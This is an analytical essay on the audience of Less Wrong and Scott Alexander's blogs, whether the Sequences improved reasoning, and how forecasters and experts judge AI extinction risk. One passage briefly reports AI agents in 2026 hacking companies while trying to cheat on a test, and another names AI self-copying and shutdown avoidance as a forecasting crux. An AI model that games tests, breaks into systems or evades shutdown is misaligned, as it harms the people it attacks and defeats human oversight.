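If Less Wrong's 4.2 million users in 2025 had all been different American adults, the site would have reached 1.6 percent of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States. About half of the people who answer the site's surveys live there. If the same is true of its visitors, the figure falls to 0.8 percent, and removing duplicate devices and accidental visits would lower it further. Stephen Hawking's popular-science book *A Brief History of Time* has sold more than 10 million copies. Many buyers never finished it, but paying for a book shows more interest in its subject than visiting a web page does.

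One year's traffic leaves out people who read the site earlier and stopped, so the total number of readers since 2009 must be larger than any single year's. Adding the yearly figures together would overstate the total, because regular readers would be counted again each year.

Scott Alexander's blogs have a steadier audience, and their yearly surveys give a minimum for its size. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Results 2020* (2020) reported 8,043 participants. After the move to Astral Codex Ten, *ACX Survey Results 2024* reported 5,981 and *ACX Survey Results 2025* reported 5,975. The questionnaire is long, so the readership must be several times larger than these numbers. If only one reader in fifty took part in 2025, the blog would have had about 300,000 readers. That equals 0.1 percent of American adults, and many of the readers live outside the United States.

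The audiences also overlap. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 48 percent of respondents to that year's census of Less Wrong users had also taken the Astral Codex Ten survey. Adding up the readers of the essays, the blogs and the fan fiction would count many people two or three times.

Direct advocacy about AI reached a larger audience faster. *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years, came out in April 2025. The AI Futures team wrote it with Scott Alexander's help, and Lightcone Infrastructure designed the website. By the end of the year it had drawn about 5 million users and 10 million page views, so this single document had more users in nine months than Less Wrong had in its best twelve months. Less Wrong, which has thousands of essays, had more page views per user, about five compared with two.

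Lightcone Infrastructure also estimates that around 100 million people read or watched articles, videos or social media posts about *AI 2027* elsewhere. This is a guess, and Lightcone was raising money partly by pointing to the project. The two most popular videos had about 13 million views between them, so most of the 100 million would have to come from smaller items, and some people may have been counted more than once because views don't measure individual viewers. Even a tenth of the estimate would exceed a year's traffic to Less Wrong.

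The popular books are harder to place on this scale. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI risk that MIRI launched in 2025, made the *New York Times* bestseller list. A place on the list depends on how a book sells relative to others in a given week, not on its total sales. The book also argues directly about AI, so its buyers were not choosing a course in reasoning.

### The people who answered the census

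Less Wrong's users have surveyed themselves since 2009. The first survey drew 166 respondents, and the next, in 2011, drew 1,090. There were 1,195 in 2012, 1,636 in 2013 and 1,503 in 2014. The number peaked at 3,083 in 2016, when the organisers aimed the survey at what they called the "diaspora", people who had moved from Less Wrong to related sites. It fell to about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020, rose to 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023, then fell to 279 in 2024. The site's *Surveys* index lists a census that opened in December 2025 but no results for it, so the 2024 figures are the newest.

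Changes in the number of census respondents are a poor guide to the site's popularity, because turnout depends heavily on publicity. Less Wrong had its record year for traffic soon after a census that drew a tenth as many respondents as the one in 2016. In 2022, 172 of the 186 replies came in the first week, which suggests that hardly anyone took part except people who were already checking the site. In 2023 the organiser advertised the census in one place after another to see what worked, and got three times as many replies.

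The respondents have much in common. The table compares the large 2012 census with the smaller ones of 2022 and 2024. The 2012 figures come from *2012 Survey Results* by Scott Alexander, who ran the census at the time. Its percentages include people who skipped the question, which changes them by a point or two.

| | 2012 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,195 | 186 | 279 |
| Average age | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.0 |
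| Male | 89% | 89% | 92% |
| Living in the United States | 55% | 51% | 49% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 85% | 83% | 78% |
| Students | 41% | 20% | 19% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 61% | 72% | 71% |
| Working or studying in computing | 38% | 59% | 58% |
| Working or studying in AI | 3% | 18% | 15% |
| Atheist | 83% | 76% | 78% |

Fewer than 40 percent of American adults have a bachelor's degree. The share among the 2012 respondents was well above that, even though two fifths were still students. Most of the other change over time was in occupation. The share of respondents in AI rose from one in thirty to more than one in seven, either because people who liked the site went into AI or because people in AI found the site. The census data are not enough to determine which.

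The group also differed from the general public in its politics. In 2012, 36 percent of respondents called themselves liberal, 30 percent libertarian and 28 percent socialist. Conservatives, one of the largest political groups in the United States, made up 3 percent in 2012 and 5 percent in 2024. Any plan to improve a whole society's reasoning would need to reach conservatives, and there were very few among the regulars.

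Alexander also calculated that there was one respondent for every 484,000 people in the United States and one for every 367,000 in Finland, the highest rate of any country. He thought the survey had missed some people, including friends who centred their lives on the community but didn't see the survey because they used its chat channel or only went to meetups. Another user had counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments, while only about 600 respondents had ever commented. Even quadrupling the total to allow for such people would still leave a very small group.

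Many regulars had not read most of the Sequences. In 2012, 25 percent had read all or nearly all of them and another 17 percent about three quarters, but 42 percent had read about a quarter or less, including 8 percent who had never heard of them before the survey. A larger share, 56 percent, had read every chapter of HPMOR published by then. In 2022, 40 percent reported reading nearly all of the Sequences. That rise might reflect better reading habits, but with only 186 respondents, the 2022 census probably drew more heavily on the most devoted readers.

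### An average IQ of 138

Respondents who gave an IQ score reported an average of 138.7 in 2012, 136.8 in 2022 and 137.4 in 2024. IQ tests are scaled so that the population averages 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. About one person in two hundred scores 139 or higher.

The IQ figures come from a minority of respondents. In 2012, 382 of 1,195 people gave a score, or about a third. About a quarter did so in 2022 (46 of 186) and 2024 (66 of 279). People who have taken an IQ test, remember the result and want to report it are likely to have done well, which could raise the average substantially. If the 813 people who left the question blank in 2012 had an average IQ of 120, the average for everyone would have been 126.

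The scores are also uncertain because people may misremember them. In 2024, a quarter of those who gave their age when tested had been eleven or younger. Different tests also give different scores, and some people will have picked the best of several or relied on an online quiz.

Alexander knew that readers had ridiculed the earlier figures, and he defended them with other evidence. Respondents reported average scores of 1,486 out of 1,600 on the SAT, the American college admission test, and 32.7 out of 36 on its rival, the ACT. According to published conversion tables, these scores correspond to an IQ of about 143 or 144. He also asked people to take a free online IQ test, and the 378 who reported a result averaged 126. He trusted that test least, because it agreed poorly with the other measures and people had complained that it behaved oddly. Because all four measures averaged above 125,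 he concluded that the true average was in the 130s.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the SAT and ACT scores come from the same sort of volunteers, who also chose whether to report them. The same bias would push all three numbers up together. Alexander found that people who reported higher IQs also had higher SAT scores, but that would happen even if everyone had added ten points to their IQ. The online test was the only one where respondents decided to take part before knowing their score, and it gave the lowest average by a wide margin. The regulars were probably well above average, but the census can't show by how much. An average of 126 would still put the typical respondent in about the top 4 or 5 percent of the population.

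### How readers found the site

In 2012, 24 percent of readers had arrived through a link on another blog, 22 percent had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias, 22 percent had come through HPMOR and 12 percent through a friend. Among the linking sites, Common Sense Atheism and the technology forum Hacker News sent the most people, twenty each, followed by Reddit with fifteen.

HPMOR kept bringing people in long after it ended. It accounted for 29 percent of respondents in 2022 and 22 percent in 2024. Of the 42 people in the 2024 census who had joined the community within the past year, eight came from HPMOR and nine from Alexander's blog. The news media brought in very few people. Four respondents in 2022 (about 2 percent) and five in 2023 (about 1 percent) had found the site through a favourable news report.

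Women made up 14 percent of the people whom HPMOR had brought to Less Wrong by 2012, against about 10 percent of all respondents to the site's census. Alexander considered the difference minor. Fan fiction is widely thought to have a mostly female readership, so either this story appealed mainly to men from the start or its female readers were less likely to move on to Less Wrong. The census can't show which, because it missed anyone who enjoyed the book but never went on to the site.

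A few of the story's readers became important donors to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. MIRI asked nearly everyone who gave it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it, and the *Timeline of the rationality community* records that four of them named HPMOR. Such donors are useful to a small charity, but their number doesn't show how many people read the book.

### Were they like this before they started reading?

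The census has questions on religion that resemble the survey of former students Yudkowsky imagined in his waterline essay. In 2012, 59 percent of respondents came from families that believed in God, at least lukewarmly, and about 5 percent called themselves theists. In 2024 the figures were 63 percent and 9 percent. Taken alone, these figures look like the result he hoped for.

The census had no control group, and nobody recorded what the respondents believed when they arrived. A reader who came from Common Sense Atheism had probably given up religion already. Alexander found that people who had been in the community longer were less likely to believe in God. Reading the essays could have changed their minds. Believers might also have tired of a site that treated religion as a standard example of error, and left. Or the first arrivals, who came from Overcoming Bias, might have been less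 religious than later ones. Distinguishing these explanations would require surveying people as they arrived and again years later, including those who had stopped reading.

Comparing readers with the general public can't show whether a blog taught its readers to think differently or attracted people who already did. The organiser of the recent censuses, who writes as Screwtape, made such a comparison in *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*. He used answers from Astral Codex Ten's readers and from the General Social Survey, which has long questioned a representative sample of American adults. This can measure how unusual the readers are today, but not how unusual they were before they found the blog.

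Respondents were far more likely than the average citizen to be male or to be programmers. Reading essays on probability could not have caused the first difference, and few people take up programming because of such essays. Respondents therefore probably also differed from the start in traits that reading might have changed, such as a taste for argument or a distrust of religion. How much of the difference in those traits existed before they began reading is a matter of judgement.

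### The readers nobody surveyed

There is good evidence that the regulars were mostly people already inclined to the work. Censuses taken twelve years apart, under different organisers and with very different turnouts, found much the same young, male, educated and irreligious group. This evidence does not cover other readers.

Those other readers far outnumber the respondents. If 2025 brought almost twice as many users as the year before, 2024 must have had a little over 2 million, or at least 7,500 for each of the 279 people who answered that year's census. Respondents in 2022 spent about twenty minutes a day on the site, whereas the average visit lasts a little over three minutes. The surveys would miss a nurse who found one essay on wishful thinking through a search, thought it useful and never returned.

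The outer circle of readers seems to have been less committed. In 2012 nearly half of the survey's respondents were "lurkers", who read without posting. About three quarters of them had not taken the previous year's survey, while about three quarters of those who had posted on the main part of the site had taken it. Less active readers evidently came and went. They weren't necessarily less suited to this style of writing, and may have been programmers with less free time.

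Ideas can also spread without anyone following a link. A journalist might learn from Alexander not to trust a single study and teach that to readers, and traffic data would not show the connection. This kind of influence could be wide, but it is the hardest to check because many other writers on statistics teach the same thing.

A survey asking a random sample of the public whether they had heard of Less Wrong, the rationalist community or effective altruism would measure awareness in the general population more directly. It would need to control for false recognition, because some people claim to know a name they have never heard, out of politeness, carelessness or confusion with something similar. Many people would recognise the ordinary word "rationalist", for example, without having heard of Yudkowsky. The usual precaution is to include an invented name in the list. If 3 percent claimed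 to know Less Wrong and 2 percent claimed to know an invented website, the true figure would be nearer 1 percent than 3. Then asking people to describe what they had heard of would remove more of the mistakes.

Even regulars sometimes give joking or careless survey answers. When the 2023 census asked how likely it was that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus, two people, about 0.4 percent of those who answered, put it at practically 100 percent. The audience being measured may be less than 1 percent of the country, so errors of that size can make up a large part of the result.

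## Did readers come to reason better?

To find out whether the Sequences improve anyone's reasoning, a researcher would have to decide who reads them. The researcher could recruit people who had never heard of Less Wrong, randomly assign half to read the essays, and give the rest something equally long, such as popular science. A year later, everyone would take a reasoning test, including those who stopped reading early. Random assignment would make the two groups alike at the start, so any difference at the end would probably come from the reading. Waiting a year would show whether the effect lasts, and using problems unlike those in the essays would show whether readers had learned a method or only some answers.

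A study of moderate size would be enough. If test scores typically vary by 25 points from person to person (the standard deviation) and reading adds 5 points on average, about 400 people in each group would give the researcher an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of statistical significance. The harder part would be getting 400 people to read hundreds of essays they hadn't chosen.

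Nobody appears to have published such a trial of the Sequences, HPMOR or Scott Alexander's blogs. The lack of a good test may once have excused this, but in 2016 the psychologist Keith Stanovich, an adviser to the Center for Applied Rationality, and his colleagues published a general test of rational thinking. Stanovich had received almost $1 million from the John Templeton Foundation to develop it.

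There is little evidence from classrooms either. A philosophy professor reported in 2011 on how students reacted to Less Wrong, but their reactions don't show whether their reasoning changed. The closest thing to a measurement comes from the site's own censuses, which sometimes included questions that test reasoning.

### When was Thomas Bayes born?

In 2012 Alexander asked respondents to guess the year Thomas Bayes was born and to state how likely their guess was to be within 20 years of the truth. The answer is 1701, so guesses from 1681 to 1721 counted as correct. Of the people who were about 50 percent confident, 17 percent were right, compared with 60 percent of those who were about 90 percent confident. Overall, average confidence was 34 percent, and about 16 percent of the guesses were correct.

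Alexander called these results "atrocious" in *2012 Survey Results*. He had hoped that newcomers were lowering the average, so he looked at about 210 people who had been in the community for at least two years and had earned at least 100 points from other users' votes. They did just as badly. He found this especially discouraging because overconfidence is easy to measure and responds well to training, and because the previous year's results had been good.

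A single question is a poor test of calibration, though, because even a well-calibrated person can be wrong about any one claim. If one misleading clue fools a thousand people, the whole group looks overconfident. Alexander suspected that the modern feel of Bayesian statistics had misled people into placing Bayes too late. The median guess was 1780. He compared the result with an earlier experiment on untrained people, but those people had answered different questions.

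The misleading clue only partly excuses the respondents. The correct range was only 40 years wide, so someone who thought Bayes might have been born any time in a 200-year span should have been about 20 percent confident. Many people gave much higher figures. After two years on a site about reasoning, the regulars still didn't allow for how little they knew about this subject.

The 2023 census included a similar question about the weight of Opportunity, a NASA Mars rover. About 12 percent of guesses were within 10 percent of the correct answer, 185 kilograms, while respondents on average gave themselves a 22 percent chance of being that close. They were again about twice as confident as they should have been. This question could also mislead people, since the whole spacecraft weighed 1,063 kilograms at launch and some may have remembered that number. Two awkward questions can't show that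 readers are worse calibrated than other people, but they don't support the claim that readers are better.

### Five puzzles from psychology

The Center for Applied Rationality got more encouraging results. It added five questions to the 2012 census, adapted from published experiments on errors of reasoning, and 1,101 people answered at least one. Its analyst scored respondents' involvement with Less Wrong by how they used the site, how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been in the community, how many points they had earned and whether they had been to a meetup. He then compared the most involved third with the least involved third.

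In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, but most people say it's impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. If she is, she is a married person looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is a married person looking at her.

Another puzzle is about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Which has more days in a year when over 60 percent of the babies are girls? The smaller hospital does, because small samples stray further from the average. If each birth is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, the smaller hospital will have about 55 such days and the larger about 25.

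Respondents also chose between $55 today and $75 in 60 days. Impatient people take the $55, even though waiting would earn them 36 percent in two months, a return few investments match. A question about migraine drugs tested whether adding an obviously inferior third option would draw people toward the drug it most resembled. The last question tested anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number. Each person drew a random number from 0 to 999, said whether the tallest redwood was taller or shorter than that many feet, and then guessed its height.

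| Question | Earlier studies | Least involved third | Most involved third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, Anne and George: correct | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| $75 later rather than $55 now | about 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Two hospitals: correct | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| Migraine drugs: resisted the decoy | no figure | 44% | 57% |
| Redwood: feet added to the guess per 100 feet of random number | 28 to 55 | 9 | 17 |

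Respondents did better than the people in the earlier studies on all four questions that allowed a comparison. More involved respondents gave better answers on three of the five questions. Involvement made no clear difference on the other two. Almost everybody chose the $75 on the money question, and the most involved respondents did slightly worse on the anchoring question, though that could easily be chance.

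The analyst also compared people by how much of the Sequences they had read, which comes closer to measuring the effect of the essays. Without the redwood question, people who had read nearly all of the Sequences gave the less biased answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for people who had read about half and 57 percent for people who had never heard of them.

Intelligence explains little of this difference. On the first puzzle, the gap between the most and least involved respondents was 27 points, and it shrank to 24 when the analyst adjusted for IQ and college admission scores. On the hospital puzzle, it shrank from 18 points to 16. The adjustment was rough, because respondents reported their own scores and about a quarter had none to report. The analyst also couldn't adjust for other differences, such as having taken a statistics course or liking puzzles.

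### What else could produce the gap?

Regular readers may already have known the puzzles. Less Wrong constantly discussed the psychology of bias, and although the analyst tried to pick errors the site had not covered in detail, one user believed the question about Jack and Anne had appeared there before. Remembering that the answer is yes would not show that a reader had learned to reason better. In 2023 the organiser tested whether people would rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone, and many respondents told him they could tell what he was testing.

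Devoted members may also have tried harder, since the survey was long and had no time limit. One user tested this by counting the questions people left blank. Those who solved the first puzzle skipped about 17 and those who failed it skipped about 18, a difference small enough to be chance. But blanks are a crude measure of effort, because a careless person can answer every question.

The migraine question has a separate problem. Of the two sensible choices, one drug cost $350 a year and prevented 70 migraines, and the other cost $100 and prevented 50. Choosing the expensive drug was supposed to show that a respondent had resisted the decoy. But a respondent could also choose it after calculating that preventing the extra 20 migraines costs $12.50 each and deciding that avoiding three hours of agony is worth more than that. Involved members may just have been more willing to do the calculation.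 A proper test would have shown some respondents only the two sensible options.

More involved respondents did better on the puzzles with a correct answer, but not on the redwood question, which tested anchoring. The puzzles reward methods that people can learn, such as checking both cases or asking about sample size. Recognising the trick helps less with anchoring. Many respondents must have realised what the redwood question was testing, but they still had to estimate a height with the random number fresh in their minds. If the essays taught anything, it may have been methods for problems that people recognise as problems, with little effect on the errors they make without noticing. But one question about trees is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

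### How a gap can arise from who stays

Long-standing members can outscore new ones even if the site teaches nobody anything. Suppose 1,000 people discover it in the same month. Of these, 300 are careful reasoners who would score 85 percent on a test like this one, and the other 700 would score 45 percent, for an average of 57 percent.

Careful reasoners enjoy the site more. After two years, 210 of them and 70 of the others are still reading, and nobody's score has changed.

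| | Careful reasoners (85% each) | Others (45% each) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 300 | 700 | 57% |
| Two years later | 210 | 70 | 75% |

Someone who compared the 280 veterans with a new group of newcomers would find an 18-point gap and might credit the essays. These numbers are invented, but the gap matches the one between people who had never heard of the Sequences and people who had read nearly all of them. The same selection happens with any long book, since people who already like careful argument are more likely to finish it.

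In this example, selection explains the whole gap only if careful reasoners stayed at seven times the rate of everyone else, which is a large difference. If the real difference was smaller, something else, possibly learning, must have produced the rest of the gap. Selection can also hide learning, because if the best reasoners found nothing new in the essays and left, the veterans' scores would understate what the others had learned. The 2012 census tested everyone only once, so it can't separate learning from selection.

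### Clearer thinking and practical results

Alexander had doubted the practical value of all this since the site's first weeks. In *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* (2009), he used "extreme rationality" to mean what Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias taught beyond the good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. He accepted that ordinary good sense is hugely valuable but questioned how much the extra training added, counting only practical gains such as money, status and scientific discoveries. When another member had asked readers to list what they had gained, few replied, and most of their answers weren't very practical. He also saw no sign that successful people in history had formally studied such techniques. One reason he gave was that people often know what they should do but lack the will to do it, and a better theory of evidence doesn't help with that.

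This is a good argument against reading the Sequences to get rich, but a weaker one against the plan to raise the sanity waterline. That plan needed people who could judge an unfamiliar argument, whether or not their careers improved. Alexander thought the material had made his own thinking clearer, and he did not count that kind of benefit. But he was relying on his own impression, and someone who had learned only a new vocabulary might feel the same clarity.

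Later critics on Less Wrong went further. One thought that the project had more or less stopped at teaching people about biases, and that this wasn't enough to make them sane. Another replied that some readers had gained a great deal while others had come to harm or done harm, and that nobody knew how to tell in advance which would happen. His worst example was the Zizians, a small group on the fringes of the rationalist community that police have linked to several killings. Neither a few terrible cases nor a few success stories show how the essays affect a typical reader.

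Yudkowsky raised a more ordinary danger in "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People", that readers will find biases mainly in their opponents. They would then become harder to persuade and feel more rational than before. The puzzles on the 2012 census couldn't have detected this, because nobody has a stake in whether Anne is married. To test for it, a researcher would have to give people flawed arguments on both sides of a question they cared about and see whether they caught the flaws equally often on each side. That would also be a much better test of how readers handle arguments about AI. One user who had met many members in person described some as impressively rational in daily life and about as many as "terribly irrational", and he expected the second group to do very well on the census puzzles.

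### What readers say they gained

Many readers believe that the material changed them permanently. In the 2023 census, the organiser asked which lesson people had absorbed most deeply and used most often. Fourteen people named the rule that beliefs should "pay rent", and another fourteen named noticing confusion. Conservation of expected evidence, the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take) and the reminder that a map is not the territory were each named by five people.

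These answers show that some readers still remembered the lessons and thought they were using them. But naming a favourite lesson doesn't show that someone applies it at the right moment, and the census missed people who had read many essays, gained nothing and left.

The participant who defended the project in the later discussion said that after reading the Sequences he stopped arguing about politics online, which had been taking up a lot of his time. Through friends in the community, he also started looking after his health and bought some bitcoin. He admitted that he couldn't know how his life would have gone otherwise. He gave most of the credit to talking with people he trusted in a small local group, and wrote that reading alone didn't have the same effect.

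He gave up political arguments because the people in them seemed to him to keep making the same obvious mistakes, with no intention of learning. He may have been seeing real errors that he used to miss, but a reader who had learned to dismiss opponents would describe the change in the same way.

### Is reading enough?

Psychologists have found a few habits that reduce errors. One is to ask why a first impression might be wrong, which helps against biases such as overconfidence and anchoring. In a typical experiment, however, the researcher tells people to do this just as they make a judgement. Someone who read the same advice in an essay months earlier has to remember it without a prompt, usually when they feel most certain that they don't need it.

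In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) reviewed the evidence on whether training against bias lasts and carries over to new situations. They found only twelve adequate studies. Eleven tested games or videos, and most of these found that the games still had an effect after a delay and worked better than the videos. Only one study tested whether the training carried over to a different setting, and it found some signs of transfer. The review concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

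None of this research tested anything like the Sequences, whose length and repetition may partly make up for the lack of feedback in reading. But games worked better than videos, which suggests that people learn more by making choices and finding out they were wrong than by watching an explanation.

HPMOR's mysteries offered some of that experience, but readers disagree about how well its hero tests his own ideas. One critic on Less Wrong complained that Harry usually thinks of a single clever explanation, stops looking for others and turns out to be right. For instance, soon after lecturing Hermione on testing her ideas, he decides without testing that a magical drink makes people want a sip just before something funny happens. Another reader pointed out that Harry does run experiments on how magic is inherited and what makes a spell work. What readers learned may depend on which scenes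 they remembered.

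## Do better reasoners take AI risk more seriously?

Even if the essays had made every reader a better reasoner, they would have prepared those readers for AI only if better reasoning led to a sound view of it. The cautious form of this premise is that people who reason well will judge AI risk more accurately. Yudkowsky assumed more when he listed his institute among the causes that would gain from a more rational public, because the institute would gain only if good reasoners became more worried about AI.

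Better reasoning should make people less concerned about AI if they start out too worried. If the evidence supports a 2 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, a careful reader who starts at 0.1 percent should worry more after studying it, and one who starts at 30 percent should worry less. Better reasoning raises concern overall only if most people underrate the danger, and the two sides disagree about whether they do.

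Accuracy is also hard to check, because forecasters demonstrate it over many events and extinction can happen only once. One forecaster might put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent and another at 10 percent. If humanity survives, that result barely favours the first forecaster, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 (99 percent to 90 percent). If it doesn't, nobody can score either forecast. Researchers therefore test indirectly, by finding people who have judged other questions well and asking them about AI.

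### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped found, ran a tournament that compared them with experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months in 2022.

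Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that helped other people forecast better. Nobody could score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

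The institute defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive, and a catastrophe as at least a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The table gives each group's median estimate for 2100. The specialists are the experts on the risk in question.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
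| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |

These results count against the idea that good reasoners will be especially worried. Superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, gave AI extinction about an eighth of the probability that AI specialists gave it. Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* that the two groups were supposed to reach a shared answer by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. After months of discussion, their estimates still differed widely.

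But the superforecasters considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to end the human species. A 0.38 percent chance of losing about eight billion people is an expected loss of some 30 million. Someone could accept the superforecasters' estimate and still think governments should spend a good deal on the problem.

The groups also disagreed about risks other than AI. The specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction by nuclear weapons was about seven times the superforecasters'. People who spend their careers on a danger may generally rate it higher, either because they know more about it or because worry led them to study it. But for catastrophes short of extinction, the groups differed nearly sixfold on AI and only twofold on nuclear weapons, so something about AI seems to have widened the gap.

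### Two months of structured debate

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how it brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read each other's arguments and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk over the rest of the century.

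Neither group had moved much toward the other by the end. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. An existential catastrophe here includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

One of the best cruxes they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close the gap by only about one percentage point out of twenty, on average, with each possible answer weighted by how likely participants thought it was. A dramatic result might shift participants' views much more, but they could not count on getting one.

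The sceptics and the worried group both gave roughly a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass humans at most economically important mental work by 2100. They were also much closer on long-run risk. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Much of their dispute was therefore about how fast things would go wrong and whether people would have time to respond.

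*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, studied participants whom the organisers chose because they disagreed about AI risk. People with settled views are probably the hardest to persuade, and the debate can't show how a thoughtful person with no opinion would have responded to the same arguments.

### How good reasoning can leave people further apart

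The debaters may have hardly moved because they were stubborn, but people can also disagree this much while following the rules of probability perfectly. In the odds form of Bayes's theorem, a person multiplies their starting odds by the likelihood ratio. Suppose two careful people see evidence that is five times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 5, so each of them multiplies their starting odds of a catastrophe by 5.

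The first person starts at 0.1 percent, or odds of 1 to 999. The evidence moves her to 5 to 999, or about 0.5 percent. The second person starts at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and moves to 5 to 9, or about 36 percent. Both gave the evidence its full weight by multiplying their odds by five, but the gap between them grew from about 10 percentage points to about 35. He may wrongly think she ignored the evidence.

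More evidence would eventually bring their estimates together. After five independent pieces of the same strength, she would be at 76 percent and he would be above 99. But the debaters in the 2023 study were far apart. A sceptic at 0.12 percent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of a little over 200 to reach the worried group's 20 percent.

Bayes' theorem doesn't determine what a person should believe to begin with. A sceptic might start from history, in which many people have predicted the end of the world and none has been right. A worried person might start by assuming that creating something more capable than oneself is dangerous unless there is a good reason to think otherwise. Both starting points are reasonable, and people can't settle which is better by taking a course in probability.

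People can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. In 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked into companies while trying to cheat on a test. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the attack as a reason for greater worry, as Noah Smith reports in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). Someone who expects AI to escape human control will see the attack as an early case of it. A sceptic may answer that all new technologies have alarming accidents, even the technologies that engineers later make safe. That sceptic would put the ratio close to 1, so the attack would barely change their estimate of the risk.

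### The superforecasters underrated AI progress

The tournament's 2022 forecasts about AI's distant effects won't resolve for decades, but many of its shorter-term questions already have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by the middle of 2025. Three were about how well language models would do on standard tests: MATH, which uses competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. The models did much better than most participants expected. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

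| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, which shows how much better the experts' forecast fitted the result. If the three tests were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 17 in the experts' favour. They aren't independent, since one general improvement in language models could raise all three scores, so the real figure is lower. The groups also forecast whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave this an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

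Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that things will change slowly, but that habit misled them about AI, which was improving quickly. They also made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Someone who worries about AI can reasonably discount their low estimate of the danger, because they underestimated how capable AI would become.

That argument is limited because the scores measure what AI can do, while the extinction estimate also depends on what people and machines will do with those abilities. The sceptics in the 2023 debate expected very capable AI and still gave catastrophe a tiny probability. Learning that such AI will arrive sooner should raise their estimate somewhat, because people would have less time to prepare, but it doesn't refute their view that people would cope.

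Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, which weakens the interpretation that the better reasoners in the tournament were less worried than the specialists. The institute also found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so on this evidence, skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't predict how worried someone is about AI.

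Even a strong relationship would have left some doubt about whether forecasting skill carries over to AI risk. Superforecasters earned their records on questions with quick answers, where they could learn from mistakes and look up how often similar things had happened. They can't practice that way on AI catastrophes. The same doubt applies to the specialists, who have never had feedback on extinction forecasts either.

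The two groups have since moved closer on some subjects. In the first results of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, published in late 2025, superforecasters and experts gave similar answers to most questions about AI's progress and its social effects. Where they differed, the experts usually expected faster progress. The 2023 debate had already shown, however, that people who agree about capabilities can still disagree about extinction.

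### Did worry come before expertise?

Sceptics similarly object that specialists in AI risk are self-selected. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a strong reason to study the risk, while someone who finds the idea silly will work on something else. A panel of specialists will therefore be worried even if the evidence is poor. The same self-selection makes it hard to tell what the Sequences taught their readers.

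A broader survey partly answers the objection. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Most people who present there went into the field to build AI, so a prior fear of it can't easily explain their answers.

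These researchers may still be more likely than other people to expect AI to become very powerful, which could be why they chose the field. Those who worry about its future may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. And knowing how to train language models does not make someone good at predicting how governments will respond to them.

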